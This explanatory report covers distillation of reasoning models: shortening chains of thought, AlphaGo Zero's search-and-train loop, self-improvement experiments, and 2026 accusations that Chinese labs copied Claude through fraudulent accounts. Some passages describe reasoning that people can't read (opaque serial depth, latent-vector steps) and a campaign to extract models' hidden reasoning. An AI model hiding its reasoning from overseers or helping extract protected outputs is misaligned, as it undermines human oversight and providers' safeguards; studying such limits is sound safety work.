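DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or code. Each expert's training data included each problem twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and check. DeepSeek then used RL to train the expert to combine the two styles even without the instruction. Finally, it used rejection sampling to pick good, concise answers from the experts and fine-tuned V3 on them.

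To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained its older model V2.5 once on short chains of thought and once on data from the experts:

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | Average tokens | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of thought | 31.1% | 718 | 74.6% | 769 |
| Data from the R1-based experts | 37.4% | 783 | 83.2% | 1,510 |

On programming, the new model improved while its answers grew by only 9%, and it used fewer tokens per correct answer than before (about 2,090 instead of 2,310). On mathematics, its answers almost doubled in length, and the tokens per correct answer rose from about 1,030 to 1,810. The model evidently gained some of R1's mathematical ability only by reasoning for longer, though DeepSeek didn't test how well it would have done at the old length.

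### Shortening the traces

Much of what reasoning models write is repetition, so developers should be able to cut some of it with little effect on the answers. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) divides methods for doing this into two strategies: compressing the chain of thought, and adjusting the amount of computation to the task. TokenSkip, for example, scores how important each token is and leaves out the less important ones. O1-Pruner builds a limit on length into training. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and newer models need fewer tokens for a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

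Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, took a less direct approach. They trained models to cope when somebody cuts their reasoning off. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, writes a full trace r and an answer y to a question x. The software then keeps a random fraction of the trace, anywhere from nothing to almost all of it, and shows only this beginning r̄ to the student. Training minimises the forward KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the answer:

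loss = KL( teacher(y | x, r) ‖ student(y | x, r̄) )

The loss covers only the answer, so nothing in it rewards short reasoning. The students wrote less anyway. For Qwen3-4B, trained and tested on the same kind of problem with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per correct answer before | Tokens per correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
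| GSM8K | 94.5% | 93.6% | 783 | 247 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 2,810 | 1,570 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 84.9% | 81.3% | 1,209 | 660 |
| Dolci (mixed mathematics) | 34.2% | 24.2% | 6,915 | 3,328 |

The token counts here are averages over correct answers only. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model kept almost all of its accuracy with far fewer tokens. In one example from Silvestri and Cetin, a problem about sharing lollipops, the original model subtracts 5 from 25, divides by 4, then checks both steps again and looks for anything it missed, while the trained model does the arithmetic once and stops.

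One way to check whether such training helps is to compare the trained model with the original model cut off at a similar length. On MATH-500, the trained model averaged about 1,900 tokens, including its failures. The original scored only 80.8% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the training clearly helped. On Dolci, the trained model averaged about 4,200 tokens and the original scored 23.3% with a limit of 4,096, so the training did little more than a cut-off would have.

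The teacher's poor answers may explain the Dolci result. The teacher was wrong about two-thirds of the time and often ran close to its token limit, so the student learned to reproduce many bad answers. When Qwen3-4B trained on the much easier GSM8K problems instead, it improved on Dolci from 34.2% to 39.3% but lost five points on MATH-500. The results in the table are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of several saved versions of each model by its score on the same test.

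A second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, rose from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH-500 after training on Countdown, a simple number game, while its correct answers stayed about the same length. Countdown is unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. The model may have been failing to give its answers in the required form before the training.

This kind of training is cheap. Generating a trace of L tokens takes 2NL FLOP, and training on half of it, the average, takes 3NL. If the average answer shrinks from L to L′ tokens and training uses Q questions, then, ignoring the prompts and the teacher's scoring of the answers:

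break-even answers = Q × 5L / (2 × (L − L′))

Model size cancels out of the break-even calculation because the teacher and student are the same size. The GSM8K version of Qwen3-4B trained on 8,000 examples, and its average answer fell from about 880 tokens to 270, so it breaks even after roughly 29,000 answers.

Other researchers train a model to reason by passing internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next, then to skip steps it doesn't need. One such model roughly matched ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning on GSM8K while generating 92% fewer tokens. It still works through intermediate steps, but people can't read them.

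### Problems that need steps

To produce a token, a model sends the text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. This is a forward pass. A layer can do many calculations at the same time, but if each calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many fit into one pass. Writing a token gets around the limit, because the next pass can start from what the model has just written. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens:

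longest chain of dependent layers = L × T

Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so it runs through 80 layers in sequence before the first token of a direct answer. With a chain of thought, it averaged 270 tokens on GSM8K, making the longest sequence 270 × 80 = 21,600 layers.

Opaque serial depth, a related measure first defined by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written chain of thought. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses this measure. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the paper, wants to use it as a rough gauge of how much step-by-step thinking a model could do without people being able to read it. It also matters for cost, because reasoning that doesn't fit within this depth has to be written out in tokens.

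Long multiplication looks like a clear example. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of a number being multiplied. For example, 33,333 × 3 is 99,999, but 33,334 × 3 is 100,002. A model that answers directly writes the first digit first, so it must do all the carrying before it writes anything. It can't memorise the answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, more than 100,000 times the number of parameters in Llama-2-70B.

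A model that has learned a theorem in training can skip steps every time it uses it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. With the formula n(n + 1)/2, the model gets the answer, 500,500, in three operations. Somebody had to work out the formula first, but it takes little space to store and works for every n.

Repeated squaring is a better example than multiplication. When multiplying two eight-digit numbers, the 64 products of single digits don't depend on one another, and there are known ways to add them and handle the carries in parallel. A network could in principle do the whole multiplication in one pass, if training found such a method. In repeated squaring, you square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some very large number, and then do the same to the result, a thousand times in all. Nobody has found a general shortcut that works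 without knowing the factors of the divisor.

The limit on serial steps probably doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K either, since those problems usually take fewer than ten steps and Llama-2-70B has 80 layers. More likely, training on answers alone gives the model too little information about how to reach them. Yu and colleagues mention work by Yuntian Deng and others, who removed the written steps gradually during training instead of all at once. This gave much better direct answers, though still worse than those with the steps written out.

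The tasks that Yu and colleagues distilled successfully are more like the theorem. Ignoring a misleading opinion is the same skill whatever the question is about, so a model can learn it once, whereas the intermediate numbers in a word problem are different every time. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models solved most cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, even when they had to answer without reasoning. These puzzles follow a few familiar patterns, which the models may similarly have learned from their training text.

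### Reasoning models with thinking switched off

Even with thinking mode off, reasoning models also tend to beat the models they came from on mathematics and science. This suggests that RL stores better reasoning in the parameters. Epoch AI used this lead to measure the gain from training, to which it attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement.

Toby Ord reads the same data differently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. To correct for this, he plotted the newer model's accuracy against the length of its output and compared the older model with the trend at the same length. Whatever gap remains is the gain from training alone:

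| Test | Total gain (points) | At equal length | From longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the set) | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice competition) | 49 | 4 | 45 |

By this count, longer output accounts for 63% to 92% of the improvement. Ord's trend lines are based on few data points from one model, and a straight line can't hold near 0% or 100%. He accepts this but argues that any reasonable curve would still show a smaller gain from training than from longer output.

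The two readings partly differ over what caused the gains. The older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, in which case RL was essential even to the gains Ord attributes to length, because it taught the newer model to use the extra tokens. For someone who wants cheaper answers, though, Ord's equal-length column is more useful, because it shows the gain from training without more tokens per answer, which is small on all three tests.

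Switching thinking off doesn't remove the chain of thought, since the model can still write out its steps in the visible answer. Researchers have to make it answer immediately to find out what it can work out in a single forward pass. Epoch AI, pointing to a related post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, writes that more RL doesn't seem to increase the number of steps a model can do within a pass. But it also notes that what models can work out in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially. This growth doesn't seem to come from RL and may depend on larger models.

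If a model must be larger to answer with less reasoning, compute will fall by less than the number of tokens. For example, a model that needs a tenth of the tokens but has five times as many active parameters uses half as much compute per answer.

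## AlphaGo Zero: repeated rounds of search and training

The methods in the previous sections transfer ability from a teacher to a student once. AlphaGo Zero repeated the transfer many times and went from playing random moves to playing far better than the best humans. Its success is a major reason some people expect the same from language models.

### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The search uses the network to explore many possible continuations before choosing a move. Using the network alone is like having a language model answer directly, and adding the search is like having it write a long chain of thought first.

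Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. For each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The software records every position, how often the search tried each move there, and who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.
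4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

Within a simulation, the search follows whichever move has the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the search's average estimated result for the move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a higher P and shrinks as N grows.

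Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 70%, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.10. The network gave move B 30%, and the search has tried it 20 times with an average result of 0.20. A scores 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 and B scores 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. The training target for this position would then be 25% for A and 75% for B, compared with the network's original 70% and 30%.

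Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for each position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

where v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is the share of visits the search gave it. The second term trains the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, as in Hinton and colleagues' original distillation. The teacher here is the same network with search added.

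Each round improves the program only slightly (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), so it needs many rounds. DeepMind's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. A new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network.

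Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's "training compute" was inference, used for search. If a game lasts 200 moves, 29 million games need about 9 trillion simulations, and each simulation runs the network roughly once. Training covered 6.3 billion positions. The earlier rules of thumb imply that training on a position takes as much compute as three runs of the network, so training took the equivalent of 19 billion runs, or 0.2% of the total.

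### How much of the search the network absorbed

DeepMind measured the finished program with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Every program got five seconds per move. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability.

| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
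| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | not reported | 3,055 |

The network alone came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan. By the usual Elo formula,

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating difference / 400))

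it would win about 37% of their games. In two years, an ability that had required a search on 176 GPUs had become available from a single run of a network. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, puts the network alone at roughly the level of a human professional.

The other 2,130 Elo points still depended on search at every move. The Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, though the formula is unreliable over such a large gap. The full program had five seconds per move, enough for about 20,000 simulations at the speed of the self-play games, so it used about 20,000 times as much compute per move as the network alone.

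Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it doesn't mean that the network had stored 59% of the ability. The contributions of the network and search also can't be cleanly separated, because a better network makes each simulation more useful. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's, and it used a twelfth as many TPUs.

A little search may recover much of the gap. The 2,130 points average about 500 for each tenfold increase in simulations. Even at that rate, 100 simulations would lift the program above AlphaGo Lee, and the first simulations probably help more than the later ones. The trained program could therefore use a small fraction of its full search compute and still be one of the strongest players in the world at the time.

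According to Ord, training stopped helping when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the search. One run of a network may be unable to reproduce some of what a search does, as with repeated squaring in the previous section. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero took so long to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. Following a ladder requires working through a long series of forced moves, which suits a search much better than a network with a fixed number of layers.

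### Expert iteration and amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They named it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They used about 1/100,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board.

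In their first round, the researchers trained a network on the choices of a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations a move. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it played about as well as the search it had learned from. When the researchers then used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search.

Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%, which is worth 42 Elo points. The 97% win rate from adding the network is worth about 600. If every doubling helped equally, the plain search would need about 14 doublings, or some 20,000 times as many simulations, to match the network, which slowed the search by only a factor of two.

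According to Anthony and colleagues, the gain in each round is limited by how much better the search is than the network and how closely the next network can match the search. The loop stalls if the search is no better than the network, because training on its results then brings no improvement. It also stalls if the next network can't learn from the search, because the following round then has no better starting point.

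They also found that the form of the training data matters. Two networks predicted the search's preferred move almost equally well, but the one trained on how the search spread its visits across all moves was 50 Elo points stronger than the one trained only on the chosen moves, because it had learned which mistakes matter. Written reasoning traces resemble the chosen-move data, because they record what the teacher wrote but not how likely it was to write something else.

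Paul Christiano developed a similar idea, which became known as iterated distillation and amplification, while working on AI safety. He wanted to train AI on problems whose answers people can't check. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of the current model answer those, and combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can answer harder subquestions in the next round.

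This version needs no game result or other outside score, because the way the person divides questions and combines answers defines what counts as a good answer. It worked on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so the experiments can't show whether people could break down real problems this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

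### Did OpenAI build a loop like this?

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reaches the right answer after a long search, OpenAI can remove the dead ends from its chain of thought and train o3 on what remains. The successor then makes better first guesses and can solve harder problems, and those solutions become training data for the next model.

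On this view, a developer might not want to sell its best model. Longer reasoning raises a model's scores quickly but then levels off, so a developer with limited compute may gain more from training the next model than from answering customers' questions at great expense. It could keep its large models for its own use and sell small ones distilled from them. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI expected o3-mini to beat o1 on many programming tasks at a much lower cost.

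All this was inferred from outside OpenAI, which hasn't published how it trained o3. One would also expect more RL or a more efficient design to produce a better, cheaper model. In the same discussion, another participant guessed that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o and that o3 could simply search more widely. Gwern himself expected the method's gains to level off outside mathematics and programming.

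The evidence for single transfers is better. R1's pipeline amounts to one documented round of this kind. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the ordinary version of Grok 3 on the outputs of reasoning models, because that version did so well on AIME 2025 without long reasoning. But even several transfers in a row from different models wouldn't show that a developer can keep the process going by itself.

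Ord's version of the loop starts with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o. The developer lets it reason at length, trains a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning, then repeats the process with the new model. If this worked for many rounds, it could speed up AI progress in ways that forecasts based on pre-training would miss. Ord worries that the gains might level off quickly, that each round might need many more parameters, or that the process might take years of engineering.

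In Ord's version, the student has to answer without reasoning, which Llama-2-70B failed to learn for school word problems, as the previous section described. In Gwern's version, the student still writes out the useful steps and only has to avoid the dead ends. This is much more like what R1's students learned, so it is more likely to work, but it saves less compute on each answer.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

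The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can't pass off a loss as a win, and checking the result takes almost no computation. Math problems with known answers, code with thorough tests, and formal proofs that software can verify are almost as easy to check reliably. Epoch AI expects reasoning models to do best on tasks like these, but argues that most economically valuable work is harder to check. For example, somebody has to watch a video to tell whether it is well edited.

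A check that is only slightly unreliable can do a lot of damage on hard problems. If a model is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

A check might accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 83% of the answers this check accepts are right. If the model solves it 1% of the time, only 16% are. The loop depends on the harder problems, because the model has least to learn from those it can already solve.

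This is less worrying for a single round, because Yu and colleagues found that students learn almost as much from wrong solutions as from right ones. But those students were mostly learning to use knowledge they already had. A model that trains on its own answers round after round needs some way to tell the better ones from the worse ones, or training will only reinforce what it already does.

The search also has to keep finding solutions that the model would have missed. For a language model, the simplest search is to try many times and keep the attempts that pass the check. With 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving a problem at least once. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, the chance is only 1%. Repeated attempts therefore help with problems the model occasionally solves, but hardly help with those it almost never solves. This fits the earlier finding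 that RL didn't enable models to solve problems that their base models couldn't solve with enough attempts.

Search is easier for AlphaGo Zero than for a language model. There are at most 361 places to put a stone, and the program can compute the position that follows each move. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, so that the search might try even moves the network had rated as unlikely. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each step, and random tokens would mostly produce nonsense. Researchers tried the same kind of tree search on language models, but Epoch AI describes the results before o1 as modest.

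AlphaGo Zero also gets its problems by playing against itself, so every game is new and its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is, while language models need problems from somewhere else. One objection to Gwern's argument was that problems with checkable answers are scarce, and that other developers had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 of them. On this view, long reasoning could be a one-time improvement, because nobody had shown that the method works at the scale of pre-training.

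Some arithmetic supports the objection. Answering 120,000 problems 16 times each, at 10,000 tokens per answer, produces 19 billion tokens. Ord roughly estimates that pre-training uses around 10 trillion. Reaching that total with the same problems would take more than 8,000 answers to each. Repeated answers to the same question did surprisingly little harm in the OpenThoughts experiments, but those went up to only 16 answers per question.

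There are ways to generate text at that scale without hard problems. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) shows that a model with a fixed amount of human text can improve its pre-training by writing additional training data for itself, without help from a stronger model. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the gains from long reasoning can be fed back in the same way.

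Finally, the student must be able to learn from the results. DeepMind trained different network designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and tested each one with search. A newer design added more than 600 Elo points, and predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added around 600 more. The earlier designs had therefore failed to learn much of what the games contained.

Language models do fairly well here if they can keep their reasoning. DeepSeek's Dev3, which was as large as its teacher, lost nothing on AIME. A developer can also switch to a larger model between rounds, since expert iteration doesn't require each student to be the same size as the last. But a larger student costs more per token, so the developer would then have to distill the final model again to get a cheap one.

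### What happened when researchers repeated the process

Researchers were training language models on their own successful reasoning before o1. In STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The model trains on both kinds of reasoning, and the process repeats. On a test of common-sense questions, the trained model did about as well as a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly.

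When successes are too rare to find, STaR shows the model the answer, but the model can then write a plausible argument for an answer it couldn't have found.

*EvoCoT* is a more recent method with a similar approach. The model writes chains of thought for problems whose answers it has been given, then trains on a series of tasks built from them. *EvoCoT* (2025) reports up to three rounds with several models:

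| Model | Average score before | Best score | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 63.6 | 66.7 | no further gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported here | slight gain after round 1 | 19.3 |

R1's student gained 3.1 points over two rounds and then stopped improving. Some of that gain came from a 10-point rise on a single contest test. Qwen gained 2.3 points before declining. Llama declined after its first round, possibly because it couldn't write good enough reasoning to learn from. That would fit the earlier sections, where weaker models gained less from reasoning traces.

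These experiments started with small models, and R1's student had already learned from a much stronger teacher. *rStar-Math*, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025, ran four rounds on a 7B Qwen model with a proper tree search. A much larger DeepSeek model generated the data for the first round, so this isn't a clean test of self-improvement either. The project's three smaller models skipped the rounds and trained on the 7B model's output, which is ordinary distillation.

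Formal mathematics is a stricter test, since software can verify every step of a proof. *OptProver* (2026) trained a theorem-proving model with expert iteration and tested it on problems from optimization and university mathematics. On the optimization problems, the first round brought by far the largest gain, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 32, and each later round added less than the one before.

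*OptProver* attributes that slowdown, which an unreliable check can't explain, to limits in the data and to the hardest proofs, where length leaves little room for error. If each step of a proof succeeds 95% of the time, a 10-step proof succeeds 60% of the time and a 100-step proof only 0.6% of the time. So an early round can collect plenty of short proofs, while later rounds need more and more attempts for each new success.

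Results in the published experiments improve for one to four rounds, compared with a thousand or more for AlphaGo Zero. The comparison is a little unfair because the rounds differ so much in size. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues got clearly better results by updating the network every 24,300 moves instead of every 243,000. Small, frequent rounds let the search use a better network sooner.

RL on a language model already works much like AlphaGo Zero's training. Each step is a small round of expert iteration, with repeated attempts serving as a weak form of search. By that count, language models have been through thousands of rounds, and the gains can be large, as they were for DeepSeek's first RL model.

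But that model also learned to write much longer chains of thought. AlphaGo Zero's network became stronger without needing more computation per move, whereas much of the gain from RL requires extra computation for every answer. A developer who wants the gain without the extra computation has to add a step that shortens the reasoning, as DeepSeek did for V3. None of the multi-round experiments above measured whether the model needed fewer tokens at the end than at the start.

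## Claude's outputs and the laboratories accused of copying them

The developers in the earlier sections mostly distilled their own models or models that others had openly released. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude and other American models without permission. Such copying can make an expensive capability affordable sooner, but it may leave the company that built it with too little income to justify developing another.

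### The accusations

Anthropic made its first accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs without permission. The three companies allegedly got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and mainly tried to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools.

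In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to more companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its two reports give these numbers of exchanges:

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
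| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up text it had already collected, rather than as training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

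The count for Alibaba also changed a lot. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Either the traffic grew quickly over the summer or Anthropic later linked more of it to Alibaba.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader claims in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these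 companies' AI development and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The three companies accused in February had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* and TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot later denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

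Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with US officials in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific promises, according to a US official cited by Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times). By September, China had publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the US used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

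Outsiders can't check the most important claim, that particular companies controlled the accounts. Anthropic bases this claim on IP addresses, request metadata and similar records that only it and its partners can see. Anthropic also isn't neutral, since it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls against China.

Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit. The agencies claim that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list GPT-5 among those models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the original R1 can't have learned from GPT-5.

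Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and many describe training on American models' outputs. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training a Qwen model. The documents show that the practice is common in China, but not that anyone used fake accounts.

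Outsiders have also confirmed that copiers could obtain reasoning that American companies hide. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that a single group ran all of it. The operators sent about 16,000 requests, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the companies have since fixed.

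Evidence from the models themselves is weaker. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse to guess which ones learned from which. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

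### What the copying buys

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, compared with about 4 billion in the dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1. The estimate assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, a length that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens. The useful text may be much smaller, because an exchange includes the user's prompt, and in long coding tasks each request can repeat most of the one before.

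A shortage of data is unlikely to hold copiers back. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, but s1 improved a good deal with 1,000 examples.

Developers that copy another model's outputs still need compute for pre-training. Training a model of R1's size for one pass over 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 100 billion), or roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's whole training. Copied data can reduce the rest of that compute only if it lets a developer reach the same ability with a smaller model or less pre-training.

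Epoch AI thinks distillation can produce a several-fold saving, but probably not a tenfold one, if the model has to keep about 95% of its teacher's performance across many subjects. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. Epoch AI also considers the small models that companies distill from their own large ones, but those save parameters instead of training data, and neither saving can be easily converted into a compute saving.

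Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If copying made an outsider's compute four times as effective, a tenfold gap would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold one. Copying also can't begin until the model being copied is available. Anthropic claims that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but MiniMax would still have needed time to train on the outputs.

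Laboratories that copy a model's outputs also still need reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, following Lambert, argues that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale to reason well across many kinds of tasks. On-policy distillation can provide this practice with less compute, but it requires the teacher's probabilities.

A lab copying Claude can use it to make reinforcement learning (RL) cheaper. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, which can provide the scores for RL, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments. But the student model still has to generate its own attempts, which takes compute.

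Nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, copying contributed a lot but can't fully explain the narrower gap.

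### The effect on prices and access

Charging per token makes sense for a customer who uses each answer once, but a developer copying the model can use the same answer to train a model that serves millions of people. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that getting repeated use from one expensive query is the attraction for Chinese developers who are short of compute.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new capability and sells it for $10 per million tokens, $5 of which covers running costs. It has to sell 200 trillion tokens to recover the billion. A copier that buys 100 billion tokens pays $1 million, which recovers $500,000, or 0.05%, of the development cost. If the copier then offers a similar model for $3 per million tokens, the developer may have to cut its price long before it has recovered the billion.

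Users benefit when an existing capability becomes cheaper. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The risk is that copying will lead developers to invest less in new capabilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument about research generally, and Epoch AI notes that it would apply to AI if copying removed the need for experiments. So far it hasn't, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

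A developer could also keep its best models for itself or for selected customers. Gwern argues that a strong reasoning model may be worth more for training its successor than for sale, which is more convincing if rivals can copy whatever is on sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public, though it may restrict them for reasons other than copying. It still offers Fable, its best generally available model, so the threat of copying hasn't stopped it from selling very capable models.

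China may also limit access. On 16 October it proposed adding AI models to its list of controlled technology exports and began requiring companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). What counts as exporting a model is still unclear, so the effect on open releases is hard to predict.

### Defences and their results

Developers have mostly protected the reasoning instead of withdrawing the model. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. The effect should be substantial, since the OpenThoughts student learned far less from shortened traces. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect extraction, checks the identity of suspicious users and bans accounts. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, according to *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment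 protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, from the French technology site Clubic.

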